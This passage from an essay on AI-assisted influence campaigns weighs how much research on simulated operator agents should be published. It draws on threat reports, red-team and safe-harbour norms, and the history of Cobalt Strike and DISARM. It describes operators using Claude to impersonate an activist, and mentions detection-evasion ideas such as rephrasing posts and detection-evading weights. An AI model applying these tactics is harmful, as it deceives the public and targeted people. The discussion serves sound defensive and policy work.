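*Distribution*, or getting a message in front of people, depends heavily on who the operator is. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media carried the material. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on FM. A state with a radio station can reach people without thousands of followers on X, but a marketing firm or a person with a script has no such outlet.

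AI search tools may make distribution easier. In October 2026, a likely AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate may trust the answer more than a stranger's post, and the operator needs neither followers nor a long-lived account to reach that person. Mako reports that Russian networks have published millions of low-quality articles for AI developers to use as training data. If operators can reliably spread claims through AI tools, cheap text will become more valuable to them again.

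Nobody seems to know much about what changes people's minds. Meta describes a Russian campaign that promoted articles in the United States about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. During the campaign, its operators also distributed surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively. Some states evidently want to know whether their campaigns work and will pay to ask real people. The Malaysian platform's dashboards mostly counted likes and views. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, which would inflate the figures without showing that anyone had changed their mind.

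### Reach, persuasion and votes

The threat reports contain much better evidence of reach than of persuasion. Anthropic and OpenAI rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads in six ascending categories, starting with Category One for content confined to a single community on one platform. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three, and the Central African radio operation in Category Four. OpenAI put one of its two Chinese campaigns, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy, in Category One.

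These ratings may understate what the methods could achieve, since Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience. But a high rating would not show that a campaign had changed anyone's mind, because the people it reached might have ignored it or already agreed with it.

The Iranian campaign shows that even a large following is little evidence of influence. A Meta spokesperson called its reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose working together, but every attempt failed. Nobody has reported whether followers changed their views, and people who follow an account for anti-Republican memes probably disliked Republicans already.

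*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality. That seems to be the right reading of the evidence.

AI can persuade people in some settings. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is more convincing evidence than a survey answer because it costs the donor money. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), the psychologist David Rand discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates.

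These results are evidence that language models can persuade people, but they don't show how much a campaign can achieve. A participant in such a study has agreed to a conversation and pays attention to it, while someone scrolling through a feed may give a post a second or two. A campaign also competes with friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, which a controlled conversation largely excludes.

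Operators also have to get people into a conversation, so a highly persuasive agent can still produce a weak campaign. As an invented example, suppose a campaign has 80,000 followers and its agent changes the mind of one in ten people it talks to, which would be a very strong effect. If one follower in a thousand has a real exchange with the agent, the campaign holds 80 conversations and changes eight minds. If half the followers talked to it, the same agent would change 4,000 minds.

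Some operators have found ways to start such conversations. Anthropic links one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and talk to his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. Results from one-to-one studies are much more relevant here, because the contacts already trusted the activist and were willing to talk to him. An operation like this could seriously harm a few dozen people and still rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale.

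### What each layer would add

How much a release helps an attacker depends on which layer it contains and who the attacker is. The judgements below apply to testbeds like those described so far, whose agents act only on simulated platforms.

| Release layer | State | Commercial firm | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Little | Little, except as sales material | An introduction to methods |
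| Detailed results | Ideas to test with its own surveys | Ideas, and figures to show clients | Ideas that are hard to check |
| Code | Some saving of time and money | Some saving of development work | Organisation that would otherwise take a team |
| Prompts | Little | Little | Less trial and error |
| Tuned weights | Little, unless the model has learned to avoid detection | The same | The same, and more convenience |
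| Logs | Little | Little | Ready-made posts that soon become dated |

Releasing a simulator's code would help individual operators most, since states and firms already have people to write it. But it would not give individuals lasting accounts or an audience, which they lack most. The code is also becoming less of an advantage because coding models can build much of the same software. Anthropic found one operator who was preparing a course on how to run an AI-assisted operation.

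The danger of releasing detailed results would increase with carry-over, the degree to which results from a simulated population hold for real people. The Russian operators who surveyed Americans would presumably welcome a reliable ranking of tactics, but simulated rankings are not reliable for real people. A state can test them on real audiences, which an individual usually can't do. If researchers showed that a simulated population predicted real voters' reactions, the same results would become much more sensitive, especially if a state had them.

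Prompts and tuned weights are partly substitutes for each other. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) left open whether propagandists would do better with specially built models or general ones. In Olejnik's 2025 experiments, the persona in the prompt explained a model's behaviour better than the choice of model did, which suggests general ones. If so, weights tuned only to write propaganda add little to a free model with a good prompt. Operators can write such prompts themselves. Several operators that Anthropic caught kept files of doctrine and banned words, and reused them across hundreds of sessions.

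Model weights trained to avoid detection, as the DartPost bots' software was, could help an attacker's accounts last longer, an advantage that is hard to buy. The advantage would probably shrink once platforms studied the same model, but the first campaign to use it might come before then.

Logs could become sensitive for the same reason. IO Factory's platform has no moderators, so its logs can't yet be used to tell which accounts would survive moderation. If a later version adds moderators, the logs will be more useful to people who build detectors, but attackers will also be able to see which behaviour escaped removal.

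## Red-team norms and the theory of disclosure

Computer security faced this problem long before language models existed. Testing whether an attacker could get into a network means attacking it, and what the tester learns would also help a criminal. *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* (Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider, 2020) gives the usual justification, which is that defensive measures alone cannot stop every attack, so professionals use criminals' methods to find weaknesses first. The field has developed rules for attacking a system legitimately and a habit of publishing the results. AI researchers have borrowed from both, but influence campaigns differ from break-ins in ways that affect both.

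### How a security red team works

A hospital that wants to know whether criminals could reach its patient records can hire a *red team*, a group with permission to attack a system so that its owner can fix it. The hospital first signs a written authorisation, without which the same actions would usually be a crime. The authorisation sets the scope, which might include the records system but exclude the machines that keep patients alive. Rules of engagement set the hours, the methods and whom to phone if something breaks. During the test, the team logs every action so that the hospital can undo any changes and tell the test from a real intrusion.

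Afterwards the team reports privately to the hospital. If the weakness is in a commercial program, the program's maker also needs to know, because only the maker can fix it for every customer. The maker writes a *patch*, a correction to the program, and the team publishes its findings once customers have had time to install the patch.

| Element | Test of a hospital's network | Experiment on public debate | Experiment in a closed simulation |
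|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The hospital signs | Nobody can sign for the public | The research group owns the target |
| Scope | A list of systems | Hard to enforce, since readers pass posts on | Whatever the simulator contains |
| Rules of engagement | Agreed with the hospital | A platform or forum could agree to some | The group sets its own |
| Records | Every action by the testers | The agents' posts, but not their effect on readers | Everything that happens |
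| Private report | To the hospital and the software maker | No single recipient | Useful once someone confirms the weakness in a real system |
| Delayed publication | After the patch | No patch date for weaknesses in people | The same difficulty, if the result holds for people |

Authorisation is the hardest element to transfer, because public opinion has no owner who could give permission. A government cannot consent on behalf of its voters, least of all to a test of how to sway them. Security testers sometimes deceive people, for instance by sending a hospital's staff a fake email to see who clicks. But an employer has some authority over how its staff handle email and can explain the test to all of them afterwards, whereas a researcher has no such relationship with voters.

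A platform can fix some weaknesses by making it harder to open accounts in bulk, changing its feed rule, or removing a group of accounts that only promote each other. But people's willingness to trust someone who describes a painful experience can't be corrected overnight the way a programming error can.

A private report also needs a recipient. If one platform's feed has a flaw, that platform is the obvious recipient. But a finding that a certain kind of rumour spreads easily before elections concerns several platforms, the electoral authorities, newsrooms and AI companies, and telling all of them comes close to publishing it. Information-sharing centres, through which organisations exchange warnings about attacks, could pass the finding on quickly, though they have no power to repair anything themselves. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has stressed the need for structured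 incident reporting between people who work on cyberattacks and people who work on disinformation.

### Simulations and cyber ranges

The norms of authorisation and scope fit much better inside a simulation. Before each run, Buitrago López and colleagues specify the simulated network under attack, the topic and the type of campaign, which is close to a written scope. Permission is easy to get when the researcher owns the target, but it only means that the experiment itself wrongs nobody. It doesn't cover what other people later do with the software or the results.

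A *cyber range* is a closer model for an influence-campaign testbed than a red team is. It is an isolated copy of a computer network on which attackers and defenders practise. Its operators decide who may enter, restore the system after each exercise, and allow methods that would be reckless on a live network. The testbed needs the same isolation and the same control over what leaves it.

Unlike a simulated population, a cyber range can run the same software as the real network, so an attack that succeeds there will generally succeed on a real machine with the same version and settings. The testers can report it to the software's maker straight away. A campaign that succeeds with simulated voters gives researchers nothing so definite to report. If the campaign targets an AI model, though, the ordinary procedure works quite well: the researchers tell the developer privately, wait for a fix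 and then publish.

### Safe harbour for good-faith testers

Red teams work with permission, but outsiders without permission also find many flaws. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish these outsiders if they meet certain conditions. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use the country's main anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies make a similar promise to people who test their models. The legal part of the proposal would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts. The technical part matters because a company can end a study by suspending the researcher's account, without going to court. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues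 consider these a poor substitute because they are not independent of the company's interests.

Researchers who run simulations need this protection. The models that played extremists for Chen and colleagues wrote material that the providers' policies restrict, and a provider that saw only the text could mistake such an experiment for a real propaganda campaign. Providers could protect such tests with little risk, since no member of the public reads the output.

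A company can waive only its own claims. A promise from Reddit not to sue would have helped the Zurich researchers, but the forum members they deceived still would not have consented. A company in IntelEye's position could also claim protection after the fact, so a safe harbour should cover only studies that researchers registered before they started. Researchers may not want to register with a company they plan to criticise, so it would be better for a university or another independent body to hold the register.

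### Shevlane and Dafoe's model

The case for publishing software flaws is that attackers will find them anyway and defenders cannot fix what they don't know about. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this reasoning also holds for AI research. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages for fear of misuse.

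A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a precursor of today's operator agents, to write fake news so that others could study the threat and learn to detect it. The team published the code and dataset, gave the larger models' weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights openly some months later. It borrowed its justification from computer security, arguing that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to know the attack, and that secrecy does not work.

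Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, which they call its *offence–defence balance*. Publication helps attackers little if they would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from each other (*counterfactual possession*). It also helps them little if they cannot use the knowledge, perhaps because they lack the necessary money, equipment or skills. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, for instance when someone studies a detector to learn how to avoid it.

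These considerations imply that publication helps attackers of middling ability most, those able to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". A simple way to express the idea is:

gain from publication = chance of being able to use it × chance of not getting it otherwise

Suppose a paper describes a method but includes no code. An actor's gain from the paper is the chance that they can use the method multiplied by the chance that they wouldn't find it otherwise. In this example, with invented values, an individual has a 10% chance of being able to use it and a 95% chance of not finding it otherwise, so the gain is 0.095. For a well-resourced state, the two chances are 95% and 10%, so the gain is the same. A marketing firm with 70% for both gains 0.49, about five times as much. If the researchers also publish working code, the individual's chance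 of being able to use the method might rise to 60%, and the gain to 0.57. Each release layer therefore has its own range of actors who gain most from it. Shevlane and Dafoe write that code is most useful to less capable attackers, and trained weights to those who can't afford the training.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise, each of ten groups could justify publishing by calling its own contribution small.

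Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A warning about an obvious danger adds nothing, but knowledge of one hidden flaw among many can be very valuable. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution after publication and whether a good one exists. There may be no good solution if the weakness is part of how the system works, if defenders cannot detect the attack, or if the attack would overwhelm any defence. A solution must also spread, which is easy when a website's owner can fix it with one change but slow when millions of people must each adopt a remedy. The greater the potential harm, the larger the net effect of disclosure, whether good or bad.

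Software flaws do well on most of these points. A patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and may install itself over the internet. Door locks do much worse. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He was following the norms of his own field, but fixes for locks hardly spread. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

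Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse, like the problem with the locks, is hard to fix, because AI can take a person's place in social life. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Telling the public to distrust what it reads has a similar drawback, since people may also stop believing true reports.

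Detection solves only part of the problem. When the Grover team removed the fake articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone who has the detector can filter their own output this way before posting it, and Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make such systems freely available.

They tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their model leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so the conclusion is not quite an argument for secrecy.

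Part of the argument is out of date. In 2019, two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 to prove that outsiders could do so, but anyone can now download a far better model, so withholding a plain text generator would achieve very little. The point about social fixes is still much stronger, because people still judge strangers by what they say about themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe also expect large platforms to be the defenders best able to make relevant discoveries themselves, which weakens the case for publishing to help them. But smaller platforms and civil-society groups don't have Facebook's research staff, and academics can't check a platform's claims about its defences if all the knowledge stays inside the company.

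### A detection signature and a ranking of strategies

Under the model, the case for disclosure differs between results from the same testbed. For example, a research group might find a new *detection signature*, a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes operator agents from ordinary users, and also rank several campaign strategies by how far each one moved simulated beliefs.

| Question | Detection signature | Ranking of strategies |
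|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Only by losing accounts and guessing why | States and large firms could partly find it with surveys, individuals hardly |
| Could they use it? | Yes, if they can change the behaviour | Yes, if it holds for real people |
| Would defenders find it anyway? | Large platforms perhaps, others less often | Platforms can see what spreads but not what persuades |
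| Is there a fix? | The signature is part of one | For strategies that rely on fake accounts, but not for persuasive arguments |
| Does the fix spread? | Quickly, if a platform applies it centrally | Slowly, if it depends on warning the public |

Whether to publish the detection signature depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to avoid. If it flags accounts that use very similar wording, an attacker can easily have a language model rephrase every post. Publication could then make the signature worthless within days, so a private report to the platforms would be better. If it instead flags accounts that mostly re-share one another, as the simulated operators did in the USC experiments, operators can avoid detection only by promoting each other less, which loses them part of the benefit of coordinating. Such a signature would remain useful after publication, and independent researchers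 could check how often it flags genuine fan clubs.

If a ranking of strategies did hold for real people, attackers could use it immediately, because switching strategies takes no new software. Defenders would benefit only as fast as they could prepare a response. Platforms could respond more easily to a strategy that depends on hundreds of fake accounts than to one that depends on a convincing argument, which they can hardly ban.

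Some accurate findings about strategies help defenders more than attackers. For example, the gap between reach and belief in the Murcia experiments could help a platform set its priorities, but an attacker learns little from it about what to do instead.

### What happened when attack tools became public

The debate about publishing attack software is older than the one about AI, and it has produced some data. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, reports that critics say free tools arm criminals and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters say the tools educate defenders, keep testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, found very little evidence for either view and set out to collect some.

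The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes a study of how attackers reuse public attack tools. A researcher compiled 80 projects in many configurations, extracted the patterns in the resulting code, and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. He took another 29 script-based tools from existing reports. Attackers most often reused code for hiding a program in a computer's memory and tools for controlling a machine remotely. Some had copied code with little understanding of it, while others adapted it or built it into their own tools.

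Even groups that could write their own software used public tools. For two years, Turla, which Litvak gives as an example of sophisticated misuse, used the free testing framework Metasploit to gain its initial access to networks. If a break-in failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anyone could have used. An influence operator might value published agent code for the same reason, so a state's ability to build its own agents doesn't mean it would ignore a free one.

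Public code also helped defenders. Litvak used it to write signatures that recognise the code inside malware, and Intezer used this method to find samples from the hacking group Lazarus that had gone almost undetected. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* notes that attackers can use a public project unchanged, but that detection rates are high for well-known projects. Litvak still doubted that the most complete tools do more good than harm.

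Attackers commonly reuse offensive security tools. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists many threat groups that have obtained them. Elastic, a security company, reported in 2024 that these tools accounted for about 54% of the malware alerts it observed. But this evidence can't show how many attacks would have failed, or never happened, without the tools.

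Research on *exploit code*, which takes advantage of one particular flaw, comes closer to measuring the effect of publication. An early study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found a strong link between publishing such code and attacks that used the flaw. However, publication might only appear to increase attacks because it helps defenders notice those already happening (TMCnet, 2020).

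Cyentia Institute's later *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* tested that possibility with data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code appeared before a patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations did not fix the flaw any sooner, and detection signatures took longer to arrive than under a coordinated process. Overall, exploitation was almost 15 times as high for flaws with public exploit code as for those without it, and it affected six times as many organisations.

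The factor of 15 probably overstates the effect of publication, because flaws in widely used software attract both researchers who publish and criminals who attack. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* gives figures that suggest publication matters less. Public code existed for 6.5% of flaws, but only 1.3% had both public code and known attacks, so about four in five of the flaws with public code had no known attacks. About two-thirds of the exploitations observed in companies involved no known public code, although many of those attacks don't need exploit code.

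The harm from disclosure was clearest where no patch existed. A software researcher can avoid that situation by waiting a few weeks, but waiting doesn't help an influence researcher who discovers how to exploit a common habit of mind, because there will never be a patch for it.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a test case for whether a vendor can restrict an attack tool to legitimate users. It is a commercial program, first developed in 2012, that lets a red team imitate an intruder who already has access to a network. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* reports that a licence cost $3,500 and that the vendor met US export controls and also tried to sell only to legitimate security professionals.

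Criminals used pirated copies instead. According to Microsoft, attackers used one to hijack more than 80% of the computer system of Ireland's health service in 2021. Over two years, hackers used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes the response. In March 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, a health-sector information-sharing centre and Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, to act against the servers behind the attacks. Police in several countries joined in, and by July 2024 they had flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers eventually took down 593. Fortra says the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in two years.

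That figure comes from Fortra, which sells the program, and other measures show a smaller change. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still made up about half of the offensive security tools the company detected on attackers' servers in 2025. Its share had fallen, partly because rival tools such as RedGuard and Supershell were spreading and partly because Recorded Future had started to detect more of them. The company's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* listed Cobalt Strike among the ten malware families that appeared most often in submissions to it in the first half of 2026. These figures are compatible with Fortra's, since a tool can become rarer and keep a large share of the market. They also suggest that some attackers moved to other tools.

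A group that plans to share an operator agent only with vetted users should expect copies to escape eventually, as copies of Cobalt Strike did. Those copies would also be harder to remove. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* explains that the partners targeted illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. If the agent had an ordinary open-source licence, no copy would be illegal, so the group could not take the same legal action. Cobalt Strike also depends on control servers that investigators can find by scanning the internet, whereas a copied operator agent might leave little trace except ordinary-looking posts.

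Influence operators may not adopt published agents as eagerly as hackers adopted Cobalt Strike. Hackers know almost immediately whether a tool has broken into a computer, so good tools quickly gain a reputation, but propagandists may never find out whether a post changed anyone's mind. Which agents spread would probably depend more on price and convenience than on effectiveness.

Attackers also ignore some published methods. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point to adversarial examples, images with small calculated changes that make a vision system misread them. The paper that made adversarial examples famous first appeared in 2013 and has more than 18,000 citations, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which anyone used the standard technique to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to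 use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt a technology if it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. By these criteria, published operator code would appeal most to individuals who lack the skill to build their own.

### DISARM, a public catalogue of influence techniques

Influence research has its own precedent in DISARM, the catalogue from which the Murcia team built its campaigns, which is free for anyone to use. Volunteers launched it in 2019 under the name AMITT and modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. According to Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, version 1.6.1 of the "Red" list has 391 techniques, each with a code. A separate "Blue" list has 140 countermeasures.

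The main argument for publishing DISARM is that defenders need a common language. In a survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2022), only 38% of respondents working on influence operations had access to written guidance on investigating them, and just 15 people said theirs was public. DISARM's shared codes let analysts compare cases without reading every report. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research group, used them to compare a network of pro-Kremlin accounts on X with a fake journalist who interviewed candidates before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election. The operations looked different, but both distorted facts and divided their audience by geography. In 2023, the EU and the United States made DISARM part of a common standard for sharing information about influence operations.

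C4ISRNET's *Disarming cyber threats with ATT&CK* (2023) describes another benefit that codes for hacking techniques already provide. Analysts can use them to publish lists of the most common techniques, which help defenders decide what to protect first.

The project's own documents provide the first argument against publication. The *AMITT Design Guide* says that the catalogue is intended for people responding to disinformation, but *AMITT Frameworks*, a user guide from CogSecCollab, the group that developed the catalogue, lists "Offensive planning" first among its uses. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* says that the catalogue includes hypothetical techniques as well as historical ones, and a hypothetical technique might give an operator a new idea.

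The defensive half is also weaker. The DISARM Foundation (2024) says it has spent its very limited resources on the Red list, which covers methods of attack. The Blue list of remedies came from a volunteer workshop in 2019 and includes censorship, so the foundation advises caution in using it. Attackers therefore get a better-maintained and more reliable list than defenders do.

Under Shevlane and Dafoe's model, publishing most of the catalogue still looks right. Operators already know the techniques that analysts have observed them using, and an attacker who reads a short entry on distorting facts must still do nearly all the work. Defenders, who work in many separate organisations, gain much more from a shared list. Hypothetical techniques are the exception, because attackers may not have thought of them. To publish those, the foundation would need a better reason than completeness, such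 as a countermeasure that platforms can adopt in advance.

DISARM also omits the information that would be most sensitive. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) criticises it for lacking a standard way to score the severity of an incident, as computer security has for software flaws. Such scores would help defenders, but without them attackers can find options in the catalogue and get no guidance on which to choose.

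Simulation experiments like those in Murcia can supply that advice. If later experiments compare hundreds of combinations of DISARM techniques and the results hold for real people, researchers will have ranked tactics that DISARM only names. The fact that DISARM is already public would then be a poor argument for publishing the ranking.

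## Publication limits and access controls

Research groups mostly decide for themselves what to publish about a simulated campaign, and groups with similar software have made very different choices. Some have built simulators for others to use. Nasim and colleagues designed theirs for researchers who do little programming and promised to put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator whose agents read live posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X, but interact only with one another. In a demonstration, 150 of the 500 agents spread disinformation tailored to what Bluesky users were discussing at the time.

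| Project | Code | Prompts | Logs | Statement on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | Released | In an appendix | Viewable in an online dashboard | Says the work offers no "actionable prescriptions" for real campaigns |
| Nasim and colleagues | Promised | Detailed prompts withheld | None announced | Gives misuse as the reason for withholding prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | None announced | Extremist profiles in an appendix | Excerpts from the repeated game | Names two ways to misuse the method |
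| Olejnik and colleagues (IO Factory) | None announced | None announced | None announced | None |
| Allegrini and colleagues | Released | One sample persona | None announced | Covers only experiments on live platforms |

None of the five groups describes training its own model to run a campaign, so they had no tuned weights to release.

A group's concern about misuse is a poor guide to what it publishes. Chen and colleagues warn that others could use similar methods to "optimize extremist prompts" or to find the best places to insert extremists into a network. Yet they publish the prompts for all four extremist profiles in their appendix and compare different placements in their results. Olejnik and colleagues include no ethics statement in the IO Factory paper, but they have released less than anyone else in the table. Readers can't tell whether they are being cautious or the software isn't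 ready. They want IO Factory to become shared research infrastructure, with common scenarios and data formats, so they will probably have to choose release terms eventually.

Four more simulation papers from 2025 and 2026 raise the total to nine, six of which discuss how someone could misuse the work. Buitrago López and colleagues do so briefly. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic botnet could help someone build a deceptive one, and plan future work on detecting such botnets. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a study of persuasion between agents with hidden identities in a simulated New York, warns of targeted influence but says the experiment is not "a blueprint for manipulating users". *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) gives the most specific warning, explaining how imitations of individual users could populate a network of fake accounts.

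Nine papers are too few to establish how common such warnings are in the field, but they do show that researchers decide separately whether to describe a risk and whether to act on it. Of the teams behind the five projects in the table, only Nasim and colleagues say they withheld something to prevent misuse.

Computer security researchers can sometimes decide more easily what to withhold. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tests decoys that lure AI attackers away from real systems. The researchers withhold the attackers' full transcripts and command logs because these contain working attack methods. It is harder to tell which part of a propaganda log is dangerous, because nobody can easily test whether a post works.

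### What the field learned from GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It released the next size in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In one survey, readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. This small difference made it harder to justify holding back only the largest model. When OpenAI released that model, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

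That outcome doesn't show whether the staged release prevented any harm. Propagandists may have had little use for GPT-2 anyway, since its longer texts often wandered off the subject. They may also have used it without anyone noticing. Researchers did use the nine months for work that would otherwise have come after the full release, which is a benefit, though a smaller one than preventing a wave of fake news.

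*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) gives a more specific reason for sharing its fake-news generator, Grover. A detector built from Grover correctly classified 92% of articles, compared with 73% for the best alternative. The machine-written articles in the test also came from Grover, which favoured the Grover detector. Still, a defender who expected attackers to use Grover had good reason to want the weights.

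Both projects eventually published in full, and neither showed that its temporary restrictions had kept the model from a determined attacker. The restrictions did give other people time to prepare, so a group that restricts an operator agent today should know what it wants defenders to do with that time.

### Withholding prompts, weights or code

Researchers can publish their software but withhold the detailed prompts, describing only in general terms what the agents were told, as Nasim and colleagues did. Their simulator lets users enter a topic, choose a language model and upload a network. Outsiders can therefore run a similar experiment, but without the prompts they can't repeat the original exactly.

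The usual objection is that nobody can then check the original results. This matters in the USC study, where Orlando and colleagues say in the main text that operators received no explicit coordination guidelines in any condition. But in the appendix, they describe the prompt that lists an agent's teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the prompt did include such instructions, the gain in coordination may have come partly from them and not only from knowing who the teammates were, so the study's best-known result should be read more cautiously. Without the appendix, readers would have had no reason to question that result.

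A group that withholds its prompts can still show them to a journal's reviewers or deposit them with an independent archive. This allows some scrutiny, but two or three reviewers with little time are less likely to notice a discrepancy than hundreds of readers. A better compromise would be to publish every instruction that affects the comparison and withhold only the wording that makes posts more persuasive. The group would still have to show that this wording didn't affect the comparison.

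Withholding simple prompts also protects very little. In his 2025 experiments with small models, Olejnik described each persona by its ideology, communication style, tone, stance, age and gender. He gave eight such personas to four models and collected 11,520 political replies. The model that checked the output flagged no refusals. Someone who wants a partisan persona can write a workable prompt without help from a research paper. A prompt is more sensitive if a group has improved it over many rounds against a working detector or with human readers, because an attacker without it would have to repeat those tests.

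Tuned weights sometimes deserve more protection than prompts. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* found that a tuned model could imitate a particular person after seeing only five to ten of that person's posts, and that elaborate prompts mattered much less after tuning. An attacker with such weights could imitate strangers from their public posts, so withholding the prompts while releasing the weights would achieve almost nothing. Weights trained only to express a political persona would give an attacker little extra help, since the choice of model explained at most about 5% of the variation in how well replies in Olejnik's study matched their persona or its ideology.

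The group can publish test scores for the withheld weights and run other researchers' examples on request. Those researchers must trust the group's answers, and they can't look inside the model for signs that would help a detector. This loss seems acceptable for weights that imitate real people, but probably not for weights that merely produce partisan text.

Withholding code faces a different objection, which is that AI coding tools can rebuild it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to build and run its test system. Someone with similar tools could try to build a basic influence simulator from a published description. The IO Factory paper describes much of what they would need, including the ten phases of a campaign, the rule for moving between them and the formula for changing beliefs. If a coding tool cuts the work of rebuilding a simulator from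 six months to two weeks, withholding the code delays them by only two weeks.

Two weeks of work may still deter people who aren't very committed, but coding tools most help the least skilled attackers, whom withheld code used to stop. These tools can't reproduce measurements from human participants without access to the same people, or a model's long practice against a platform's private detector without access to that detector. A group that wants to withhold something should start with those measurements and trained models, since an ordinary simulator is becoming easy to replace.

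### Publishing only aggregate results

A group can publish average effects and withhold the results for each tactic, message or type of user. A reader would learn, for example, that a campaign lowered trust by 0.3 points, but not which posts or accounts contributed most.

Averages can hide important mistakes and surprises. For example, Chen and colleagues' final figures alone would not have shown that agents running on Claude first followed the extremists and then turned back. Olejnik and colleagues also report when beliefs changed. In the campaign for eating insects and trust in Russia, most of the change came while operators were publishing their first material. In the campaign against public institutions, the largest change came later, when operators were amplifying that material. Defenders who had only the final averages would not know that they needed to pay attention to the two campaigns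 at different times.

The group could let an independent statistician check the full data and publish a signed account of what they found. This would catch calculation errors, but it wouldn't let other researchers use the data to study new questions.

How much detail to withhold should depend on what an attacker could learn from it. In the simulated epidemic, Chen and colleagues found the largest drift when extremists occupied the best-connected positions and agents could eventually stop spreading the narrative. Targeting well-connected people is one of the uses they warn about, but any advertiser already knows that such people make good messengers. The drift figure also comes from simulated users and lacks a matched baseline, so withholding it would have protected almost nobody. A list of messages that had changed real participants' votes would be a much better candidate for reporting only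 in aggregate.

### Fictional countries and topics

An experiment's posts are safer to publish when the setting is fictional, such as the invented country that Nasim and colleagues use. The agents in *BotVerse* respond to current events instead. If Allegrini and colleagues published complete logs right after a run, the logs could contain false stories about that week's news that someone could copy.

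Using an invented subject does not restrict the tool itself. Orlando and colleagues' published prompts have blank fields for the candidate and the hashtag, so changing the subject takes a few seconds. Users of Nasim and colleagues' tool type in their own topic.

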